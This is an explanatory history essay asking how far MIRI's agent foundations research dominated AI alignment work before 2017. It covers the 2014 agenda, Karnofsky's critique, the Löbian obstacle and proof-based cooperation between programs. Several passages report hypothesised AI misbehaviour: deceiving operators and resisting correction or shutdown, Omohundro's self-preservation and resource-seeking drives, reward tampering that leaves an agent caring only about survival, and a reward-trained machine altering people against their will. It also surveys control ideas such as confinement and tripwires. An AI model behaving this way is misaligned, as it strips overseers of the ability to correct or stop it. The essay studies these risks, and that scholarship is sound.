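# How dominant agent foundations was in AI alignment research before 2017

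## What is agent foundations, and what does it mean to say it dominated?

AI alignment is the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Agent foundations approaches this problem through mathematical theory about how an idealised agent should reason and make decisions. Its proponents hope the theory will give engineers a basis for building powerful systems they can trust. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, developed and named the approach. According to a common account, alignment research before 2017 consisted mostly of this work, and experiments on machine learning systems came afterwards.

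The worry behind alignment research is that a very capable AI could work against its operators even without bad motives. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI explained why in the research agenda they published in December 2014, in a passage quoted in the forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*. An artificial agent need not share human drives such as lust for power, but almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a very capable agent would have a reason to acquire them. It would also have a reason to deceive its operators and to resist their attempts to change or debug it.

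Writers define "aligned" differently. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), an academic history of the field, calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole. In *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI reserved the word for smarter-than-human systems that reliably pursue beneficial goals. Getting a household robot to follow instructions is alignment work under the broader definition, but under MIRI's it counts only if it also helps with far more capable machines.

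### A sample problem

Suppose an agent has to bet on whether the 10^100th digit of π is a 7. Nobody has calculated that digit, so a sensible bettor would put the probability at about one in ten.

Ordinary probability theory rules that answer out. Its axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1 and require that if statement A implies statement B, then B is at least as probable as A. The digit's value follows from the definition of π and the axioms of arithmetic, so an agent that is certain of those axioms must give "the digit is 7" a probability of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, even before doing any of the calculation. The theory describes a reasoner with unlimited time to think and doesn't cover how one with only a minute should assign probabilities.

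Logical uncertainty is the study of how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to check. Some requirements are easy to state. For a digit the agent has not calculated, exactly one of the ten statements from "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9" is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1 even while the agent has no idea which one it is. The probabilities should also improve as the agent calculates. Finding a general rule that meets such requirements, and that a computer could follow, is much harder.

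The connection with safety comes from self-modification. A machine that considers changing its own program, or that designs a successor, has to judge what the new program will do. The new program's behavior is a mathematical fact that the machine usually cannot establish by checking every case.

MIRI had two reasons for working at this level of abstraction. On the agenda's page, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, it explained that nobody knew much about how superintelligent systems would work, so it chose to develop basic concepts and theory that might be useful for engineering them later. In the 2014 announcement, MIRI also argued that even when a system seems to behave well, its developers need a theoretical understanding of why their confidence in it is justified.

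### The organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. According to Burden and colleagues, MIRI originally aimed to build safe advanced AI itself and later turned to the safety problems that such AI would pose.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005, and it closed in 2024. Its researchers studied threats to humanity's survival, including AI. Much of their work was macrostrategy, which is research on how present choices affect humanity's long-run future. Macrostrategy includes the strategy of AI development but not technical alignment work. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran a grant programme for AI safety research in 2015, mostly with Elon Musk's money. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of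 California, Berkeley, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) there in August 2016. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) made AI safety a focus area in 2016, according to the Timelines site's *Timeline of AI safety*, and later became the field's largest funder.

### Narrow and wide senses

In the narrow sense, agent foundations is the theory of idealised agents. It covers decision theory, logical uncertainty, reasoning about successor agents, and world-models that include the agent itself. MIRI called these topics "highly reliable agent design".

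The wide sense covers everything in the 2014 agenda, which adds error tolerance and value specification. The main topic under error tolerance is corrigibility, which means that a system does not resist correction, modification or shutdown. The main topic under value specification is value learning, in which a system infers what people want from evidence such as their behaviour. *Agent foundations*, an entry in the AI safety wiki Issawiki, describes the term as an umbrella for all of MIRI's work under the original agenda, and adds that people may not have been careful about which term they used.

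Six papers accompanied the agenda, one for each topic. Four fall under the narrow sense, and the other two, on corrigibility and value learning, fall only under the wide one. That ratio is a poor guide to where MIRI's effort went, because MIRI seems to have concentrated on the narrow topics, according to Issawiki.

The term has since been used more loosely. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo published a history of the field, *What just happened?*, in August 2026. A commenter asked where the boundaries of agent foundations lay and whether "theoretical AI safety" might be a better name. In another exchange there, Ngo said he would count game theory for multiple agents and causal-graph theories of what an agent is. Applying that usage to the years before 2017 would bring in a good deal of academic game theory and causal modelling that had no connection with MIRI. Agent foundations would then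 make up a larger share of early research, but that share would no longer measure what people usually mean when they say that the early field was agent foundations.

### How old the label is

MIRI originally published the overview paper for its agent foundations programme on 23 December 2014 as "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". On 15 July 2016, MIRI updated its announcement to note that a Springer anthology would print the paper as "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests". The new title was meant to help readers distinguish the paper from "Value Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", a second agenda that MIRI planned to pursue in parallel.

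The phrase was already in use by then. On 18 March 2015, sixteen months before the retitling, MIRI had publicly opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website for technical discussion, after several months of private use. Many of its early users came from a closed email group on decision theory or from the group blog LessWrong, according to the forum's opening post, *Welcome, new contributors!*. Its scope was still wide from the beginning. In *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015), MIRI invited discussion of every problem in its agenda and of similar ones, and the eight articles it highlighted ranged from modal-logic treatments of decision theory to a post on modelling goal stability in machine learning.

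These dates affect any measure of the approach. A search for "agent foundations" in documents from 2010 or 2013 would miss relevant work, because researchers were studying decision theory and logical uncertainty before they used that name. From July 2016, MIRI also had a machine learning agenda, so its total budget or staff overstates what went to agent foundations. Issawiki reports that MIRI cancelled the machine learning agenda when two of its researchers left.

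### The claim and its rivals

Ngo comes close to saying that agent foundations dominated the field. He describes a field that began with Yudkowsky's vision of alignment as a new scientific paradigm, and cites an essay that compares agent foundations to Newtonian mechanics. Open Philanthropy then put most of its money elsewhere while the rest of the field grew quickly, and MIRI became, in Ngo's words, "a small, niche part of the field that it had founded". In the next post of the series, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), he describes a "partial paradigm shift" towards empirical work. He dates the start of this shift to around OpenAI's founding in December 2015, and counts the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* among its early steps.

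Ngo's account is useful, but he has a stake in the question because he now works on agent foundations, and he concedes that readers could see him as "talking my book". He also joined DeepMind only in 2018, so he has reconstructed much of what he writes about the years before 2017.

His own examples support a weaker claim than the popular one. They are good evidence that a small circle was producing unusual ideas, but rather weak evidence that most of those ideas belonged to one programme. The early community's achievements, as he lists them, include some agent foundations work in the narrow sense, namely decision theory by Yudkowsky and Wei Dai, a 2013 paper on how a logical system can assign probabilities to its own statements, and a result on cooperation between agents that reason about each other by proof. But he also lists work that is not agent foundations, including Steve Omohundro's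 argument that AI systems with very different goals would seek similar means, Bostrom's work on anthropics (how to reason from the fact of one's own existence), and the economist Robin Hanson's work on prediction markets and signalling.

Burden and colleagues describe the work before 2014 as "largely theoretical", but most of the theory they go on to describe is philosophy rather than agent foundations. Their account of the 2000s focuses on Yudkowsky, mainly for his proposals about what a friendly AI should want, and on Bostrom, for his arguments that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal and that a machine with a trivial goal could still be catastrophic. They end the period with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014. They grant that researchers in this era borrowed tools from decision theory, and they discuss the corrigibility paper. But they cover MIRI's narrower mathematical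 programme only briefly, much later in the chapter, as one of several modern research directions, under its later name "embedded agency". So the early field could have been almost entirely theoretical with agent foundations as a minor part of it.

The *Timeline of AI safety* gives yet another order. It lists forecasting (estimating when advanced AI will arrive) as a continuing focus, and dates the shift of effort towards the technical agenda to the launch of the Agent Foundations Forum.

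Together, these accounts suggest that agent foundations led the whole field for a year or two at most. If the shift towards technical work came with the forum, the approach could hardly have led the field before about 2014. Burden and colleagues date the next era, with its growing empirical work, to shortly after *Superintelligence*, and Ngo dates the turn to around the end of 2015. One can argue that agent foundations dominated technical work for longer, since there may have been very little other technical work.

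### Four things "dominant" can mean

In one sense, agent foundations dominated if it received over half of the field's money or over half of its researchers' working time. This can be tested with accounts and staff lists. Working time is best counted in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full working time or the same amount of time split among several people.

"Dominated" could also mean that agent foundations produced most of the output. A few prolific writers can out-publish a better-funded group, so the area with the most output may not have the most resources. The result also depends heavily on whether we count forum posts, which would favour a community that has its own forum, or conference papers, which would favour universities.

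An approach can also be the largest programme in a field without having a majority by any measure. For example, a programme with 30% of the researchers would be the largest if seven others had 10% each. Historians of a small field may well mean this when they call one approach dominant, and it is a much easier test to pass than a majority.

Finally, dominance can mean influence on how other people saw the problem, which an organisation can have with few staff. Researchers elsewhere might adopt MIRI's vocabulary of alignment and corrigibility, or its general picture of the danger, without working on logical uncertainty. Ngo's remark that MIRI founded the field is mostly a claim about this kind of influence, so figures showing that MIRI was small would not refute it. The book *Superintelligence* is a rival candidate for this influence. Burden and colleagues suggest that its media coverage and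 the praise it drew from Bill Gates and Elon Musk may have contributed to the later growth in research and funding.

### A share of what?

Any percentage also depends on what counts as "AI safety", and communities use the term differently. People in the alignment community often use it to mean alignment. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* notes that in other communities it also covers the safety of self-driving cars and unmanned aircraft.

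A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. In a given year, nine people might work on agent foundations in the wide sense, six of them on the narrow topics.

| Comparison class | People in it | Wide sense (9 people) | Narrow sense (6 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment researchers at nonprofits devoted to AI risk | 10 | 90% | 60% |
| All technical alignment researchers, including those in universities and companies | 18 | 50% | 33% |
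| Everyone working on AI risk, including strategy, ethics and outreach | 36 | 25% | 17% |
| Everyone working on the safety of any AI system, including cars and drones | 180 | 5% | 3% |

The nine people are the same in every row. The second row gives the technical share, which is agent foundations as a fraction of technical alignment work only. The third gives the whole-field share, which is agent foundations as a fraction of all work aimed at AI risk. Two historians who agreed on every fact about the year could still report 90% and 5%, depending on which share they used.

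The share also depends on the year, because the classes grow at different speeds. If universities and companies hired another 18 alignment researchers the following year and MIRI hired nobody, the technical share in the wide sense would fall from 50% to 25%, even if nobody abandoned the approach.

Even with the year and comparison class fixed, a measure of dominance depends on how papers are credited. Three MIRI researchers, Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, wrote *Corrigibility* with Stuart Armstrong of FHI. In the wide sense, the whole paper counts as agent foundations if papers are counted by topic, but a quarter of it goes to FHI if they are counted by organisation. In the narrow sense, the paper does not count at all.

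## Who studied the safety of advanced AI before 2013?

Agent foundations hardly existed as a staffed programme before 2013. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had some of the ideas, but its staff put most of their effort into conferences, essays and building a community. Most other people writing about the safety of advanced AI worked on something quite different from agent foundations.

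### From building an AI to warning about it

Yudkowsky founded the institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to Timelines. Until 2006, the institute gave its purpose on tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". A note in *The Plan to Singularity*, an early online proposal for such an institute, explains that a private research team would do this by designing a "seed AI", a program able to improve itself.

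Yudkowsky's early writing was mostly about what goals advanced AI should have. He used "Friendly AI" to mean advanced AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them. In 2004 he proposed that it should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, wherever those wishes agreed. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of ideas for controlling advanced AI, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) describe the proposal as still vaguely defined. The value specification part of MIRI's later agenda grew out of the proposal, so one could count it as agent foundations in the wide sense, though it was philosophical and gave mathematicians little to work on.

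Much of what the institute did in its first decade was publicity. *Singularity Institute* (2011), an encyclopedia article that a blogger copied that year, is a weak source but gives some examples. In 2004 the institute launched a website on the morality of AI to coincide with the film *I, Robot*. In February 2006 it completed a $200,000 fundraising drive, in which the investor Peter Thiel matched donations. The institute said it would spend the money on more full-time staff, one additional research fellow and a conference at Stanford, the Singularity Summit.

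The conference became annual, and in 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong. Both were central to MIRI's work by August 2011, when it announced its *Strategic Plan 2011*. The plan listed them alongside MIRI's papers and said LessWrong had over 100,000 visitors a month.

In *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014), MIRI distinguished three kinds of research. "Friendly AI research" meant solving technical problems in the design of a self-improving AI with humane values, often by turning a philosophical problem into a mathematical one. Strategic research was about how the future might unfold and what people can do now to improve it. Expository research involved less new thinking. Yudkowsky's best-known paper of the period, his 2008 chapter on AI as a global risk, is expository and strategic by these definitions.

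### The mathematics that did exist

*Research Areas* (2011), a page from the institute that a blogger reposted in April of that year, listed a "Mathematical Theory of General Intelligence" first. The institute proposed to define general intelligence precisely, and ethical general intelligence in particular, using probability theory and algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that generates it. It credited earlier work to Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Shane Legg as well as its own team. The list shows only what the institute intended to study, so we can't use it to work out how many people were doing the research.

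The clearest precursors of agent foundations came from LessWrong, where Yudkowsky developed timeless decision theory and Wei Dai developed updateless decision theory. Both theories deal with cases that are odd for humans but natural for software, because other people can copy software or read its code.

Suppose two copies of one program play a game in which each can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that considers only what its choice causes will defect, because defecting gains it a point whatever the other copy does, so both copies get 1. An agent that follows timeless decision theory acts as if it were choosing the output of the calculation that both copies run. It compares 2 points each for cooperating with 1 each for defecting, so it cooperates. Before observing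 anything, an agent that follows updateless decision theory picks the plan that looks best, where a plan gives an action for everything it might observe, and then sticks to it.

This is agent foundations in the narrow sense, but few people were paid to work on it. The best evidence is the notes of an early-2011 interview on the website of Open Philanthropy (2011). Jasen Murray commented there that the institute's visiting fellows had been formalising and revising updateless decision theory. They had also been working on ways to augment human intelligence, and two had moved from a literature review to conference demonstrations. The fellows programme was due to end that March, with a "Rationality Bootcamp" planned to replace it in the summer.

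In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, praised its conference as a venue for spreading ideas. But he said he would like to see more insights and tools for making AI development safer. His example was a "tripwire", a hidden mechanism that shuts an AI down if its behaviour departs from what its designers expect.

### Machine ethics and the basic AI drives

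Outside the institute, the most established line of work was machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that make acceptable moral choices. According to Timelines, a 2005 symposium of the main American AI association defined it as a field. In *Moral Machines* (2008), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen distinguished top-down designs, which start from an ethical theory, from bottom-up designs, which let moral behaviour emerge through learning or simulated evolution. They doubted that either would work alone and argued for combining them. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson built working systems around lists of moral duties. They had experts judge cases where duties conflicted, and designed the systems to learn a general rule from those judgements.

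Sotala and Yampolskiy treat machine ethics and the ethics of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as separate communities. AGI is AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks. Machine ethicists mostly wrote about present-day systems, so much of their work counts as alignment research only under a broader definition than MIRI's. Their work was much better organised than anything in decision theory.

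Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on "basic AI drives" is closer to MIRI's concerns. He argued that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, and MIRI later made the same argument about resources in its agenda. He also argued that agents whose preferences break the axioms of rational choice can be exploited. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what it had at the start, but less money. An AI that could rewrite itself would therefore have a reason to make its preferences consistent.

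Omohundro used standard economic theory to predict how machines would behave. Agent foundations researchers tried to fix that theory where it fails, such as when an agent faces a copy of itself. His paper gave people a reason to do agent foundations research, but it is a stretch to call the paper an example of that research.

### Papers from the AGI conferences

A few papers from the AGI conferences of 2011 and 2012 have a much stronger claim. They were about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to take the actions that bring it the most reward. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked what an AGI would do if it could tamper with itself to receive the maximum reward. They showed that some kinds of agent would then care only about their own survival, because only destruction could still threaten their reward.

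Daniel Dewey proposed replacing the reward with uncertainty about what people want. His "value learner" starts with several candidate utility functions, which score how good each outcome is, and a probability for each. It updates the probabilities as it gathers evidence and chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average score.

A hypothetical gardening robot illustrates the appeal. It is 80% sure its owner wants the meadow mown and 20% sure the owner is keeping it for wildflowers. Mowing scores 10 if the owner wants it and −100 if not, so its expected score is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. Asking first scores 8 either way, so the robot asks.

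Bill Hibbard had earlier suggested using rewards to train machines to have positive emotions towards human happiness. He withdrew that idea in 2012, because such a machine could earn its reward by altering people to be as happy as possible, even against their will. Instead, he built on Dewey's work to describe designs that would avoid the behaviour Ring and Orseau had found.

These papers are theoretical work on idealised agents, and value learning later became one of the six topics in MIRI's agenda. They and the decision theory on LessWrong are probably the best places to start looking for agent foundations before 2013, but nobody had yet joined them into one programme.

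### A cross-section of the field

These ideas were a small part of the responses surveyed by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2013). They first released the survey in July 2013, so it mostly covers work from before MIRI turned to mathematics. They sort the proposals into thirteen categories. Five are for society to carry out, two (confinement and enforcement) would restrain an AGI from outside, and six concern its internal design.

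| Category | Typical proposals | Agent foundations? |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | AGI is distant, or the risk is small | No |
| Integrate AGIs into society | Property law, trade, fostering good values | No |
| Regulate research | Review boards, treaties, surveillance | No |
| Enhance human capabilities | Copying human minds into computers | No |
| Relinquish the technology | Bans on AGI or on faster hardware | No |
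| Confinement | Sealed environments, restricted questions | No |
| Enforcement | AGIs that police other AGIs | No |
| Oracle AI | An AGI that only answers questions | No |
| Top-down design | Ethical theories, value learning | Wide sense, in part |
| Bottom-up and hybrid design | Evolved morality, reward training, human-like minds | No |
| AGI Nanny | A guardian AI that holds off more advanced AI for a time | No |
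| Formal verification | Proofs that a program's changes to itself preserve its goals | Both senses, in part |
| Motivational weaknesses | Goals that make an AGI easier to control | Wide sense, in part |

On this reading, one of the thirteen categories overlaps with agent foundations in the narrow sense, and three do in the wide sense. Even these counts are generous, because some of these categories fit only partly. Top-down design has five subheadings, and only value learning fits. Under motivational weaknesses, the best match is a proposal to make an AGI indifferent to a particular event, such as the detonation of explosives attached to its hardware, which is an early idea related to corrigibility. If we count the 34 most specific headings instead, agent foundations accounts for one (3%) in the narrow sense and three (9%) in the wide sense. Among the 22 headings that concern the design of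 the AI or its restraints, the shares are 5% and 14%.

These shares count ideas rather than effort, so a proposal that one person sketched in an afternoon counts as much as one that a team studied for years. Foundational work may also be under-represented, because it isn't a "response" to risk in the ordinary sense and the survey has no heading for decision theory or logical uncertainty. There is no obvious reason to expect bias against MIRI, since Sotala had been a researcher there and MIRI published the first version. The survey also leaves out much of the machine ethics literature because it was about present-day AI, and including that work would have made the share of agent foundations even smaller.

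The paper does praise the few items that overlap. It describes value learning as the most reliable long-term approach, if anyone could make it work, and formal verification as the only way to be highly confident that a system is safe.

### Karnofsky's critique

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he wouldn't recommend donating to the institute. He raised three objections to its ideas. The post became the most-upvoted article in LessWrong's history, according to the LessWrong Wiki's entry on him.

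He first criticized the institute's plan to build an AI whose goals were provably Friendly. He put the chance that switching on such an AI would lead to disaster at over 90%, even if a hundred experts had checked the argument for its safety. The proof might rest on a bad definition of safety, or the AI's picture of the world might be wrong, and nobody would have run experiments to find out. He also thought the institute ignored the difference between an agent and a tool. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car, and an AGI could work the same way. He thought the institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump to AGI, and he put the chance that the institute's idea of Friendliness would turn out to be irrelevant at over 90%.

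His complaint about the organisation is better evidence of what it did. In his view, "most of its time goes to activities other than developing AI or theory". He thought it published little per person, and that its core staff seemed more focused on LessWrong posts and rationality training. The organisation was also small, with a 2009 budget of $541,080, of which it lost $118,803 to theft.

Karnofsky relied on public information, so he could have missed unpublished research, but he had read a very large proportion of the institute's public arguments. After reading a draft, Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered in writing. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, he added that the institute was going through "comprehensive changes". Yudkowsky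 defended the theory in a separate reply. As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise it, he argued that an AI which only gave advice might choose a plan too complex for people to understand, so its designers would still have to make it safe.

Karnofsky criticised the institute both for betting on formal theory and for producing very little of it. People already associated the institute with mathematical proofs of safety when most of its staff were doing other work, which may help explain the popular account of the early field.

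### The turn to mathematics in 2013

This changed within a year. In an April 2013 strategy post, the institute, by then renamed MIRI, reported that it had narrowed its work from three activities to research alone (MIRI, 2013). Rationality training had moved to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and Singularity University had acquired the Summit. MIRI also planned to put less effort into public outreach, which it said had been a major focus, and to shift its research to the mathematics of Friendly AI.

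The shift had begun slightly earlier, with a MIRI research workshop in November 2012. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2013) in October 2013, Muehlhauser said that a participant was still developing the workshop's main result, and Yudkowsky said he needed to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible. MIRI was then ten months into its first year of concentrating on mathematics and was still working out how to explain the problems to outsiders.

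In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser estimated that the institute had produced about as much public Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all earlier years combined. The institute had existed for about twelve and a half years before 2013, so its output that year was around twelve times the earlier yearly average. The estimate is rough, and Muehlhauser had an interest in showing that the change he had led had worked, but he was also admitting how little the institute had produced before.

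### Could agent foundations have been dominant before 2013?

Agent foundations did not dominate these years in money or working time, even if we ignore machine ethics, FHI and everyone else and treat the Singularity Institute as the whole field. It would still have needed more than half of the institute's effort, and the evidence from MIRI, Karnofsky and the fellows programme suggests that it got much less. Nobody has produced timesheets, but the gap looks too wide for better records to change this conclusion.

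The weaker claim, that agent foundations was the largest single programme, is wrong because there was no programme. Its share of the output is more debatable. It could well be large, perhaps even most of the total, if we count only technical work about AGI and treat the papers on value learning and reward tampering as agent foundations. But that technical work consists of only a handful of papers and blog posts, so adding or removing one paper could change the answer.

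The evidence for influence is stronger. Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, telling other developers that they should listen to Yudkowsky. According to Timelines, the 2009 edition of the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky. These readers had encountered the warning that a powerful AI might have the wrong goals, but there is much less sign that they had taken up timeless or updateless decision theory.

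## What did agent foundations research produce from 2013 to 2016?

From 2013 to 2016, agent foundations researchers mostly proved theorems. Many of the theorems are about agents that have to reason about themselves or about other equally capable agents, cases that ordinary theories of rational choice handle badly. None of the main results involved training an AI system, and some of the agents they described would need unlimited computing time to run.

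### The Löbian obstacle

In June 2013 Yudkowsky announced in the LessWrong post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* a draft paper on how an agent could use mathematical proof to approve a successor. An AI that improves itself might rewrite its own code many times. He argued that statistical testing is a poor safeguard for changes that could corrupt the AI's goals, because a small risk at each change adds up. For example, if every change carried an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of getting through 1,000 changes safely would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A proof has no such risk at each step as long as its axioms are true.

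In the paper, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied "tiling" agents, which are willing to build very similar agents with the same goals, so the design repeats from one generation to the next.

Suppose an agent A is deciding whether to build a successor B, which will act only when it has proved that its action is safe. A can't check each of B's actions in advance, because if it could work them all out, B would be no smarter than A. A has to argue in general terms that any action B takes will be safe, because B will have proved it safe and proofs in this system are reliable.

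The trouble is the claim that proofs in this system are reliable. Let □p stand for "the system can prove p", where p might be "this action is safe". A needs to establish □p → p, which means that if the system can prove p, then p is true. That looks harmless, but the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a proof system can establish it only for statements that it can already prove. His theorem applies to any system S that includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. With ⊢ for "proves", it is:

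If S ⊢ (□p → p), then S ⊢ p.

The Löbian obstacle is that if agents A and B use the same formal system, A can trust B's proof that an action is safe only if A could have proved the action safe without B.

In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch of MIRI uses the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, to show how strange Löb's theorem is. Critch supposes that the hypothesis is false without anyone knowing. A proof system that could prove the seemingly safe statement "if the hypothesis is provable, then it is true" could also, by Löb's theorem, prove the hypothesis itself, and it would have proved something false.

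The proof of Löb's theorem is short, though it takes some getting used to:

1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then p". Logicians have a standard method for building such self-referring sentences.
2. Suppose the system can prove L. It can also check that proof, so it can prove that L is provable. Putting the two together, it can prove p. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it can establish that if L is provable, p is provable.
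3. Now add the assumption that the system proves □p → p. It can then establish that if L is provable, p is true.
4. That is exactly the content of L, so the system has proved L. It follows that L is provable, and therefore that p is true. The system has proved p.

A parent can avoid the obstacle by building a successor that uses a weaker proof system. For example, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, but a system that adds this consistency as an axiom can. However, each generation would then have to reason with a weaker system than its parent, even though self-improvement is meant to make successors more capable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, though by their own account these only partly solved the underlying problem. They also extended their model to environments that the agent knows only in part, but left open how an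 agent that reasons with probabilities should decide which changes to approve.

That gap matters because any practical AI would have to deal with uncertainty. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. But in its 2014 agenda, MIRI claimed that many of the same difficulties carried over to early attempts at probabilistic logic. Both could be right, because an agent could avoid the obstacle and still lack a rule for trusting a successor. Armstrong didn't offer such a rule. Twelve years later, *Understanding Trust* sketched some for agents that maximise expected utility.

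Readers of the 2013 post argued about whether the work was worth doing. One commenter thought there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, so research on any one of them would almost certainly be irrelevant. He thought spreading rationality and building a community would do more to reduce the risk. Another commenter pointed out that humans are intelligent without having solved Löb's problem.

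Yudkowsky's defence was an analogy with chess. He argued that being able to describe perfect play given infinite computing power is far from enough to build Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion, but that anyone who can't even describe it is confused about the game. He admitted he couldn't be certain that the analogy held. He also said that a precise model which visibly fails shows researchers what is missing. This is a good reason to write a first paper on a subject, but the paper's value then depends on later work.

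### Cooperation by proof

Löb's theorem makes it hard for an agent to trust its successor, but it can also help agents cooperate. In the game from the previous section, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose each player is a program that can read the other's code before it moves.

J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee had studied this version in the 1980s. Each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a "program equilibrium" as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Two copies of the Howard and McAfee program, later nicknamed CliqueBot, are a program equilibrium in which both cooperate. But if a programmer adds a comment to one copy, the code no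 longer matches and both programs defect.

A program could instead simulate its opponent to predict the opponent's action. If the opponent does the same, each simulates the other's simulation of itself, and neither finishes.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) used proof instead of simulation. Its program FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. An opponent can't take advantage of FairBot by defecting, because there is no valid proof that a defector cooperates.

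It is much less obvious what two FairBots will do. Each seems to be waiting for the other to commit first, which suggests that neither will find a proof and both will defect. Critch put the question, for programs with a very generous limit on proof length, to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists. All of them got it wrong at first, as he had himself. The two FairBots cooperate, and the proof goes like this:

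1. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates".
2. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other does. So □A → B, and □B → A.
3. Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and so is B, and by step 2 both programs cooperate. This gives □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. That is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as p. So "A and B" is provable, and both programs cooperate.

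The result depends on FairBot defecting unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. If a program instead defected exactly when it could prove that its opponent defects, the same argument would show that two copies of it both defect.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and gets 2 points when it could have had 3 by defecting. To fix this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects, before it cooperates. PrudentBot looks for this extra proof in a slightly stronger formal system. The table gives each program's score.

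| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against an exact copy | Against itself, written differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The paper uses a half-joking example to defend preferring a program that takes advantage of an unconditional cooperator. Someone with a cold can either stay at home or go out and infect others, while the virus can either stay mild or mutate to make its host much sicker, which would spread it further. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always "cooperates" by staying mild, but nobody feels obliged to go out and infect their friends in return.

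Neither PrudentBot nor any other program is the best possible, because for any program X, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. The researchers also looked for a weaker but still meaningful definition of "best", and ran into several more obstacles.

They wanted to show that a more advanced approach to decision theory was possible, not that it was practical. They did not think they had shown that intelligent agents would cooperate in real dilemmas, because their setup depends on a perfectly reliable exchange of code and perhaps on impossibly long computations.

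Their proofs also did not apply directly to real programs. The FairBot of the 2014 proof searches through proofs of every length, which no computer can do. Barasz and colleagues considered this a minor issue and left the details to interested readers, since logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch treated it as an open question and worked out an answer in 2016.

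His FairBot considers only proofs of up to k characters. The limit is a real difficulty, because the argument involves proofs about the existence of other proofs, and each layer takes up more characters. The search might reach its limit before the argument is complete. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of the lengths. Write p(k) for a statement that depends on k, and □ₙ for "has a proof of at most n characters". His theorem is:

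If S ⊢ for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then there is a threshold K such that S ⊢ for all k > K, p(k).

Here f(k) is the length limit for a given k, and it must grow fast enough to fit the extra layers. In a proof system designed for easy checking, any f(k) that grows faster than the logarithm of k should be enough. FairBot's limit is k itself, which grows much faster than the logarithm, so two FairBots cooperate once k is large enough.

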